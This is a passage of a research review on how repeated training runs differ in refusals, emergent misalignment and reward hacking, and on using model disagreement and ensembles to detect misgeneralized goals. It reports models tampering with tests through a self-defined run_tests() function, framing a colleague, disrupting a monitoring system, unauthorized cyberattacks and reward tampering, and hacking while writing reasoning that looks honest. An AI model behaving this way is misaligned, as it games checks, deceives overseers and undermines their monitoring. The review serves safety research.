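A refusal is usually a single answer, so it gives little evidence of whether a model is pursuing a goal or responding by reflex. A model that aims to prevent harm will refuse a dangerous request, but so will one that has only learned to decline prompts that resemble its safety examples. The experiment with other safety data gives some support to the second explanation, because refusals changed most on the kind of prompt that the original examples had covered.

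A model may also fail to refuse because it lacks competence. After the same post-training, the models with 150 million parameters answered 78% of the adversarial prompts, according to the judge's labels, compared with 70% at 300 million and 49% at 1 billion. The smaller models may have been worse at recognizing harmful requests, in which case their answers are not evidence of a wrong goal.

Developers can change how often a model refuses without changing what they want it to achieve. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training. One was trained on when to refuse, and the other on whether its output was safe. Such models could refuse at different rates because they avoid harm in different ways, even if they give the same weight to avoiding it.

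Overall caution is closer to a goal, because it affects many kinds of request at once. Of the three runs on Chang and colleagues' main dataset, one produced models that refused 75–78% of plainly worded harmful requests, compared with 71–73% for models from the other two. Models from that run also answered fewer harmless requests (57–64%, compared with 67–74%), but they were no more likely to refuse the adversarial prompts. They seem to have a lower threshold for refusing ordinary requests, which is a difference in disposition but not clearly a difference in what they pursue.

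Chang and colleagues also looked for the source of the disagreement inside the models. They calculated how a model's internal activity differs on average between harmful and harmless instructions, then gave each prompt a number for how strongly it produced that pattern. Adjusting a model's activity to match the numbers from another run's model closed about half of the gap between their agreement on refusals and the agreement found within a single run. Matching the numbers to the wrong prompts made agreement worse. So about half of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how strongly particular prompts trigger a similar internal signal, which needn't involve different goals. The test covered 12 pairings from one dataset.

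A chance difference from pretraining can persist through identical post-training and affect when a model applies what it learned in post-training. Such a difference might also affect when a model pursues a goal instilled in post-training, but refusal rates can't establish that. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their post-trained models, so other researchers could try a stress test for objectives on them, if models this small can perform the task competently.

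## How much broad misalignment and reward hacking differ between runs

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then sometimes talked about killing people or taking over the world in answers to unrelated questions, although its training examples contained only code. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

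A model that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless would fit this training data about as well as one that is harmful in general. The seed could therefore determine which one a run produces.

### Two seeds per model

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned copies on secure code for comparison. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including "When my existence is threatened, I would". A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scores significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code. They used two seeds, but one model has results for only one.

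The table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored, with p-values in brackets.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 3.06 (<0.001) | 4.42 (<0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (<0.001) | 1.21 (<0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (0.051) | 2.06 (<0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion) | 1.34 (0.205) | 2.29 (0.010) | Inconsistent |
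| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (0.192) | 1.00 (<0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) | None |

The other six models showed no significant effect. Only two of the 12 were misaligned with both seeds. The three inconsistent models each had a significant result with one seed but not the other, which doesn't show that the effect differs between seeds. The p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89 points, so the 0.95-point gap between its seeds has a standard error of about 1.4. Llama-3.1-70B's p-value with the first seed missed the significance threshold by 0.001.

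By the same calculation, the two seeds differ most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein classify as unaffected. Its two results differ by 0.70 points, with a standard error of about 0.25 (p ≈ 0.005). Even that difference is borderline significant after correcting for the 11 models with two seeds. Each result also compares two fine-tuned models, so chance in training the secure copy could have shifted it too.

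The study collected over a million responses, but it has only 11 pairs of runs for comparing seeds. Those pairs suggest that the seed changes how strong the effect is more than whether it appears. A strong effect will be significant with almost any seed, and the effect was strongest in the largest models (r = 0.67 between model size and effect strength, including GPT-4o).

The choice of data mattered much more. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark. They point out that medical advice is closer to the benchmark's topics, such as harm and human safety.

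Differences between bad-advice datasets are harder to judge. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned one model on each dataset and reports misaligned answer rates of 26.8% for medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice. In another experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a rate of 27.7% over three seeds, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. All three single-model rates lie inside that interval, so the gaps between them may not reflect a real difference between the datasets.

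### The same model can go wrong at different times

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning. In the seven runs that ended up misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint without significant broad misalignment. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment, and in five of the seven runs the model would still have learned at least 90% of the task.

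That checkpoint can depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, although the two runs ended with similar misalignment. A developer who chose step 24 after studying the first run would have gotten a misaligned model from the second. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds. The checkpoint also depends on the size of the benchmark, because a larger one would detect a weak effect at an earlier step.

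Results differed more between seeds on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole coding task before its truthfulness declined, but with the other, its truthfulness had already declined when it had learned about 6% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar split. Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns of learning: a model either masters the task and then generalizes from it, or does both together. They leave open what determines the pattern, but chance must play some part, since both patterns occurred in the same model on the same data.

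### Searching for a better-aligned solution

If chance often decided whether misalignment was narrow or broad, varying the training should sometimes produce a model that learns the bad examples equally well but behaves better elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a model in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

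The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which run A had the lower training loss and yet was better aligned than run B. Their measure is the largest such gap in alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

max (score_A − score_B), over all pairs with loss_A < loss_B.

Since this is a maximum over many pairs, it will usually be above zero by chance. A real alternative solution should produce a gap that remains when the test gets larger.

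| Number of questions | Largest gap, harmful requests | Largest gap, ordinary user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 200 | – | 4.1 |
| 320 | 1.5 | – |

The gap nearly disappeared on the harmful requests. Across the runs, alignment depended mostly on how well the model had learned the bad advice. The correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on the full set of 320 questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their schedules did not lead to meaningfully different solutions.

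The gap on 24 harmful requests is still too large to be random variation in the answers. The models answered each request 100 times, so a run's average over 24 requests has a standard error of at most one percentage point. If every run answered the same 24, the runs differed on individual requests, and those differences cancelled out over the full set. Chang and colleagues' models also refused different prompts while their overall refusal rates stayed close.

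The starting model also influenced which questions went wrong. Zhang and colleagues could use its internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The data and the starting model therefore seem to matter more than chance for overall misalignment, at least in this setting. The evidence is limited because the search covered one model and one dataset, started every run from the same pretrained weights, and varied the schedule instead of the seed.

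### Surface features of the data

Training data can affect misalignment through features unrelated to harm. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned. In the second, as few as 40 safe examples largely reversed this. In the third, the model stayed aligned despite the risky advice, so a small amount of safe data appeared to have made it immune.

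But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model a second time, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. Perhaps the model had learned to associate good advice with long answers, so short bad answers no longer affected how it wrote long ones. The researchers did not test this explanation.

They conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed, but a training recipe can be very sensitive to the length of its examples and still give the same result with every seed. They report no repeated seeds, so their experiment can't show whether this one does. It does show that two datasets with the same apparent content may not be interchangeable, so a seed sweep on one may be weak evidence about the other.

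### When reward hacking takes over

Reinforcement learning can produce bad behaviour without any bad examples. In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high training score in a way the designer did not intend, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. Training tends to reinforce a hack that scores higher than an honest attempt, but the model has to find the hack first, and when it does depends partly on luck.

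In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much the timing of reward hacking varies between runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a known loophole, in 325 runs of 33 recipes. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() but did not define it, so a model could write its own version that approved anything. The researchers define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

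Onset differed considerably between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model with eight recipes, using ten seeds for each. They split each recipe's runs at random into two groups of five and compared the median onsets. Averaged over many splits, the medians differed by 23.5%, with individual recipes ranging from 0% to 45%. The 0% came from the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because few of its runs reached onset before training ended. For runs that didn't reach it, the researchers recorded the last step as the onset.

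Most of this spread probably came from which attempts the models happened to sample. Data order didn't cause it, since Deng and colleagues treat each order of the problems as a separate recipe. The starting rate of hacking was a poor predictor of when hacking took over, which happened sooner in some models that rarely hacked at first than in others that hacked more often.

### How the simulator works

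SimHack predicts the distribution of onsets for a recipe without running it. It does not represent the model's weights. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, which the researchers first estimate by sampling the untrained model. Each simulated step then has three parts:

1. Take the next problems in the recipe's order and draw a set number of attempts at each, using the stored probabilities.
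2. Compare each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those not drawn.

The comparison in the second part is

a = (q − μ)/σ,

where q is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that problem. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the loophole. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts hack and the other 14 compile but fail. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so each hack gets a = (3.5 − 0.875)/0.99 ≈ 2.6, a strong push towards hacking. If the other 14 attempts had solved the problem, all 16 would have earned 3.5 and the hacks would have got no push at all. Honest success therefore holds hacking back.

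For the third part, the simulator keeps a number Δ for each problem and behaviour, which records how far training has moved the log-odds of that behaviour relative to "something else". Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ_new = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b),

where ρ depends on the learning rate. The terms A and b come from the latest batch of attempts: A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Deng and colleagues fit the numbers that determine A and b to real runs. These numbers also describe how success on one problem affects behaviour on others, so a hack discovered on one problem can spread.

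### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then simulated each of the eight recipes for the larger one 100 times.

| Predictor | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation fitted to a smaller model could beat real runs of the recipe itself partly because five runs give a noisy median. The test also exaggerates the real runs' error because it splits a fixed set of ten in half, so if one half gets the early runs, the other must get the late ones. A guess in the middle of all ten would be off by only about half as much, or 12%. SimHack did about as well as that, which is impressive for a prediction made before training.

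SimHack had less of an advantage over the five real runs in predicting early onsets. A cautious developer would want to know the step by which hacking has taken over in a fifth of runs. On a measure that penalizes late guesses more heavily than early ones, SimHack's error for this step was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to compare problem orders. They designed four orders that SimHack predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems led to early hacking, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few honest attempts succeeded. The delay from the designed orders is larger than the typical difference between repeated runs, so developers have some control over when hacking begins, even though they can't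 predict it exactly for a single run.

These results apply to hacks that a detector can recognize, in models with at most 4 billion parameters. Measures of ability can vary much less between runs. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent finished within about 2 points of one another on benchmarks, though the model and tasks were different.

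### Does hacking lead to broad misalignment?

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack in its training environments also became broadly misaligned and even sabotaged safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the models learned about the hacks from about 70,000 invented documents, and the team trained each of four models with two seeds.

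In the document version, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed. As far as two seeds can show, whether hacking appeared depended on the model and not on the seed. The misalignment that followed was less consistent. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague to gain more influence. In another, it can act to stop its company from adopting a system that would monitor it.

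| Run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor | Overall misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall rates are similar between the two seeds of each model, but the smaller model's rate of framing its colleague differed by 26 percentage points between seeds. That gap is nearly four standard errors if each rate comes from about 100 trials. The overall rates also seem too low. They equal the sum of four test results divided by six, which suggests that two dropped tests still count as zeros. Dividing by four would give 19.3% and 15.0% for the smaller model's two seeds.

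Golechha and colleagues describe the hacking as consistent and the misalignment as inconsistent. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) report a similar pattern in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, and both models reliably learned to hack and to seek reward more, but did not become egregiously misaligned. These projects used different models, tasks and methods from Anthropic's, which could explain the disagreement without any effect of the seed.

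### An experiment that counts runs

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found broad misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct after reward hacking. They tested whether they could prevent it by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers. They ran the hacking training five times from the original model and four times from the model trained on the documents, then gave each run a single misalignment score.

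The documents made the scores worse. The four runs that started from a model trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five others between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test that treats each run as one observation gives p = 1/126 ≈ 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs. One evaluation contributed heavily to the scores, and the model already did badly on it after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. The groups still differed without that evaluation (p = 0.016).

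| Score without that test | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Model trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

However, the four runs appear to share a single round of document training, and a second round with another seed might have produced a different model. The effective sample size for a claim about the documents themselves is therefore closer to one than to four.

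### Whether, when and why

Two runs can differ in whether a behaviour appears, when it appears, and what motive best explains it. A study may measure one of these carefully and leave the others unknown.

| Study | What the researchers varied or repeated | Whether or how strongly | When | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Two seeds for 11 models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learning schedules | Yes | No | No |
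| Deng and colleagues | Ten runs for each of eight recipes | Only up to the end of training | Yes | No |
| Golechha and colleagues | Two seeds per model in the document version | Yes | Plotted | Some reading of the model's reasoning |
| Jose and Stastny | Four or five runs per condition | Yes | Plotted | No |

A model might hack because it wants a high reward, because it believes the user only cares about passing tests, or because it has memorized a few tricks. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorized the tricks, since there were only three hacks to learn, and that this may be why broad misalignment was so uneven.

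Models that hack equally often can also differ in other dispositions. In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents claiming that AI systems that hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. After it learned to hack, the model gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, while a model that learned to hack without training on the documents hardly changed. This difference came from a deliberate change in training, but the models' hacking alone would not have revealed it.

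The most detailed account of a model's motive covers a single model. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. They describe it as seeking reward within each episode because they found no sign of self-preservation or of planning for reward beyond the current task.

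A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show its motive. When Golechha and colleagues penalized a model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour, it still learned to reward hack, but it more often wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly. They compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause.

Motives may vary more between seeds than hacking does. Training pushes every run towards a hack that earns reward, but it doesn't favour either of two motives that lead to the same hack, so chance may decide between them, as in Geodesic's toy models. Researchers could test this by applying Højmark and colleagues' contrastive measure of reward-seeking to hacking runs that differ only in their seed.

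## Using disagreement between models to detect a misgeneralized goal

If several runs of one training recipe have equal held-out scores but act differently on a new input, the recipe did not determine how a model would act on that input. Disagreement is therefore a possible warning sign of a misgeneralized goal. A developer can find it by comparing the models' outputs, without labeling the inputs.

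Before deployment, a developer could use it like this:

1. Train several runs and confirm that their held-out scores are nearly equal.
2. Give all of them the same large and varied pool of unlabelled situations.
3. Sort the situations by how much the models disagree.
4. Ask people to label the most disputed ones, then add these to the training data or discard the runs that chose wrongly.

During deployment, one model acts and the others receive the same inputs. If the others would have acted differently, the system flags the situation and either asks a person or does something cautious, such as stopping. The models need to share inputs because, if they ran separately, they would see different inputs after the first different action, and comparing their later actions would mean little.

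### The detection rate

Suppose that a recipe can produce two goals and that a share q of runs learn the first. Take a situation in which the goals recommend different actions and every run is competent. Then n independent runs all act alike only if all of them learned the first goal, which has probability qⁿ, or all learned the second, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of a disagreement is therefore

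1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Runs | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | practically 100% | 96% | 26% |

A seed sweep is good at finding goals that depend on chance, such as those of the maze agents that split between red and green lines. It misses errors that nearly every run shares, as in CoinRun, where nearly all agents learned to run to the end of the level.

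The formula gives the same chance of agreement whether 99% of runs learn the intended goal or 99% learn the wrong one. Five runs will usually agree in either case, but in the second they will usually agree on the wrong goal, so a developer shouldn't treat the two cases alike. Suppose a developer deploys one run and keeps four others as monitors, and a share w of runs learn the wrong goal. If the deployed run is one of them, at least one monitor disagrees with it with probability 1 − w⁴, which is 99.99% for w = 0.1, 94% for 0.5, 34% for 0.9 and 4% for 0.99. An agent like Agent-439, the only one of 512 maze agents with its particular preference, would almost certainly stand out against four ordinary agents, but a sweep of five runs would rarely include one.

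The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the pretraining seed alone determines which of two goals a model learns, with even odds. If five models come from separate pretraining runs, at least two will disagree 94% of the time, while five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model will never disagree.

### False alarms and silent inputs

Models also disagree because some of them make mistakes. If each of five models independently errs on 5% of inputs, at least one errs on 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of them. Suppose that some of the models learned one of the two goals and the rest learned the other, and that the goals diverge on one input in 100. Out of 100 inputs, the models will then disagree on about 22 because of a mistake and on about one because of their goals, so about one disagreement in 23 comes from the goals.

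Repeating the test on variants of a flagged situation should help distinguish a difference in goals from mistakes. Models with different goals should split into the same groups each time, while mistakes will tend to come from different models on different variants. The earlier checks for competence and accidents still apply.

Unfamiliar states can also cause disagreement. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes an agent that switches between a policy for reaching a target and a policy for staying safe. In one simulated episode, disagreement among its critics (the networks that estimate future outcomes) rose and fell as the agent switched policies. The paper attributes this to the target-seeking policy going to states that the safety policy had seldom visited in pretraining. Caution may be sensible in such states, but the disagreement there is not evidence of a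 wrong goal.

Conversely, models with different goals can agree on an input because both goals lead to the same action. An agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level will not disagree on ordinary CoinRun levels, however many are tested. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents on the levels where their play falls furthest short of the best possible. This doesn't require anyone to know the wrong goal in advance, but it has the same limit, because the goals must lead to different actions on some of the available levels. If no such levels are available before deployment, the researchers suggest that other approaches may be needed, such as having the agent ask for help.

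### An agent that asks for help too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two agents in CoinRun, one with the coin always at the far right and the other, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with displaced coins, where it could let the expert choose a move whenever a measure of its own uncertainty crossed a threshold.

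Five of the measures came from the agent's own action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action. With any of these, the agent did better than it did without help, but it mostly asked for help after reaching the wall at the end of the level and rarely when it passed the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better, presumably because it got some of its help early. An anomaly detector, applied either to the screen image or to the agent's internal representation of it, only roughly matched asking at random.

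To find out how much better a helper could do, the researchers trained two on the test levels, which a real developer couldn't do. Both far outperformed the other methods. The helper that received the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin.

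They did not test an ensemble, but the result is discouraging for that approach. If every run learns to ignore the coin, the runs will still agree when it is moved. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, have since built a benchmark for this problem, in which an agent must learn when to hand control to an expert without interacting with that expert during training.

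### Reward models with equal scores

A thorough 2023 test of disagreement used models that were small by today's standards. A *reward model* scores a language model's outputs, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. This training tends to find outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, which moves the reward model out of distribution.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and the other between pairs of replies from a helpful assistant. The third task was to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source.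 Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

The researchers then used one reward model to select the best of n sampled outputs and scored that output with the other reward models. The table shows average scores for summaries, using the largest reward models.

| Who scores the chosen summary | n = 1 | n = 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
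| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Reward models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Reward models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when scored by models from other pretraining runs. Scoring with models from the same run would have shown only half of this shortfall. Two models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run. Larger models didn't agree more. With 64 summaries to choose from, agreement fell from 30% at the smallest size to 26% at the largest for models from different pretraining runs, and from 59% to 43% for models from the same run.

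The rank correlation between the reward models' scores fell as reinforcement learning went on. It fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

### Ensembles reduce reward hacking

If reward models make different errors, combining several should make the errors harder to exploit. Preference-based reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry model are constrained only by differences between scores, so one may score every answer to a given prompt ten points higher than another does. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each preference pair centred on zero. They combined the scores of five models using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, the last of which penalizes disagreement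 directly. These rules performed similarly, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

The table shows how often an even larger reward model scored the chosen output above one from the original language model. The ensembles use the mean, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for assistant replies.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
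|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds did best in every row, but they take a lot of compute to train. For summaries, a single model of 770 million parameters beat an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, even though the ensemble had more parameters in total. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with one larger reward model, at least for average quality.

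The larger reward model that judged these outputs was trained on the same human preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also had the outputs rated by PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. In these ratings, single models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of varying the pretraining seed over varying only the fine-tuning seed was significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

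Eisenstein and colleagues observed reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They trained the assistant on scores from the smallest reward models and judged the quality of its replies with the larger reward model. When they lowered the penalty for moving away from the original language model from 0.05 to 0.025, quality fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble over fine-tuning seeds. An ensemble over pretraining seeds prevented most of this damage, but quality still fell from 1.75 to 1.22.

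None of the ensembles prevented every kind of reward hacking. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of replies were lists, both with the ensemble over pretraining seeds and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote short summaries with few numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues think that disagreement between reward models is useful near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but that training can push a language model far from that boundary, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

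### What disagreement can't reveal

Later work explains this limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose scores each have an error with variance σ², where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

and their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around that average, is

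σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The error in the average and the disagreement add up to σ². With five judges and ρ = 0, the error is 0.2σ² and the disagreement is 0.8σ². With ρ = 0.9, they are 0.92σ² and 0.08σ². For judges of a given quality, little disagreement can therefore mean a large error in the average. A developer who sees only the scores doesn't know σ², so they can't tell whether the judges agree because they are accurate or because their errors are correlated.

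Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if the judges were accurate and lists really were one point better. Only outside evidence of quality can distinguish the two cases. It helps to have two sources of such evidence, because with only one, an error in that source looks just like an error shared by all the judges.

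*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result for training. If the reward models in an ensemble are unbiased and err independently, the language model trained on them approaches the best attainable quality at a rate proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. Mistakes they share remain however large n is. Better ways of combining scores don't remove shared mistakes either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the usual rules (such as the mean, the worst case, and the mean minus a variance penalty) as approximations or limits of a single formula, but they all start from the existing spread among the reward models.

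How much error do models share in practice? Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for language models that judge which of two answers is better. They convert a correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges made from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and including the second seed raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. As more judges are added, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is their average correlation. At a correlation of 0.37, adding seeds could never give the equivalent of more than 2.7 independent judges.

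Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. This effective number measures how much evidence their agreement provides, not how often the majority is right. Mixing frontier and open models gave more independent evidence because the two groups shared few errors, but the majority vote of a mixed group of 11 was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%).

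Cases where two models agree but are both wrong are hard to spot. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests detectors for them, built on simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false agreement above a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Without labels, the best signal was a classifier's margin, meaning how close it came to giving the opposite answer. This scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of classifier. The better classifier's margin alone worked slightly better than a margin computed from both models, so the second model added nothing. Detectors trained on labels from other datasets did worse, at 0.64 and 0.66.

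Many studies also get diverse models in the way that takes the least compute. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one frozen language model, with 20,480 trainable weights in total, and found that they disagreed about the same answers. Such disagreement helps show what the preference data leave undetermined. But all ten layers use the same representation, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they will share any errors that come from it.

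### Training models to disagree

When nearly every run learns the same rule, a developer can instead train models to differ. Suppose all the training pictures show either cows on grass or camels on sand. A classifier could classify by the animal or by the background, and with ordinary training it will probably use whichever is easier to learn, whatever the seed.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis for such cases. A single network has several output layers, or heads, and each head f_i is a separate hypothesis about the rule. Besides the labelled training data, the method needs unlabelled data from the new setting, which should include pictures such as cows on sand. Training minimizes

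Σ_i L_fit(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i).

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labelled data, which trains every head to fit that data. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. The third keeps a head from predicting the same label for every input by pulling its overall label proportions towards expected ones. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

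Mutual information works better here than a plain count of disagreements. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" for half of the unlabelled pictures. Their mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they always agree, and also if they always disagree, because the second head then uses the same feature as the first and reverses the answer. It falls to 0 only if knowing one answer doesn't help in guessing the other. An animal classifier and a background classifier meet this condition when the unlabelled pictures mix animals and backgrounds evenly.

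Once the heads differ, DivDis chooses between them by getting labels for the unlabelled examples on which they disagree most and keeping the head that gets the most of these right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels.

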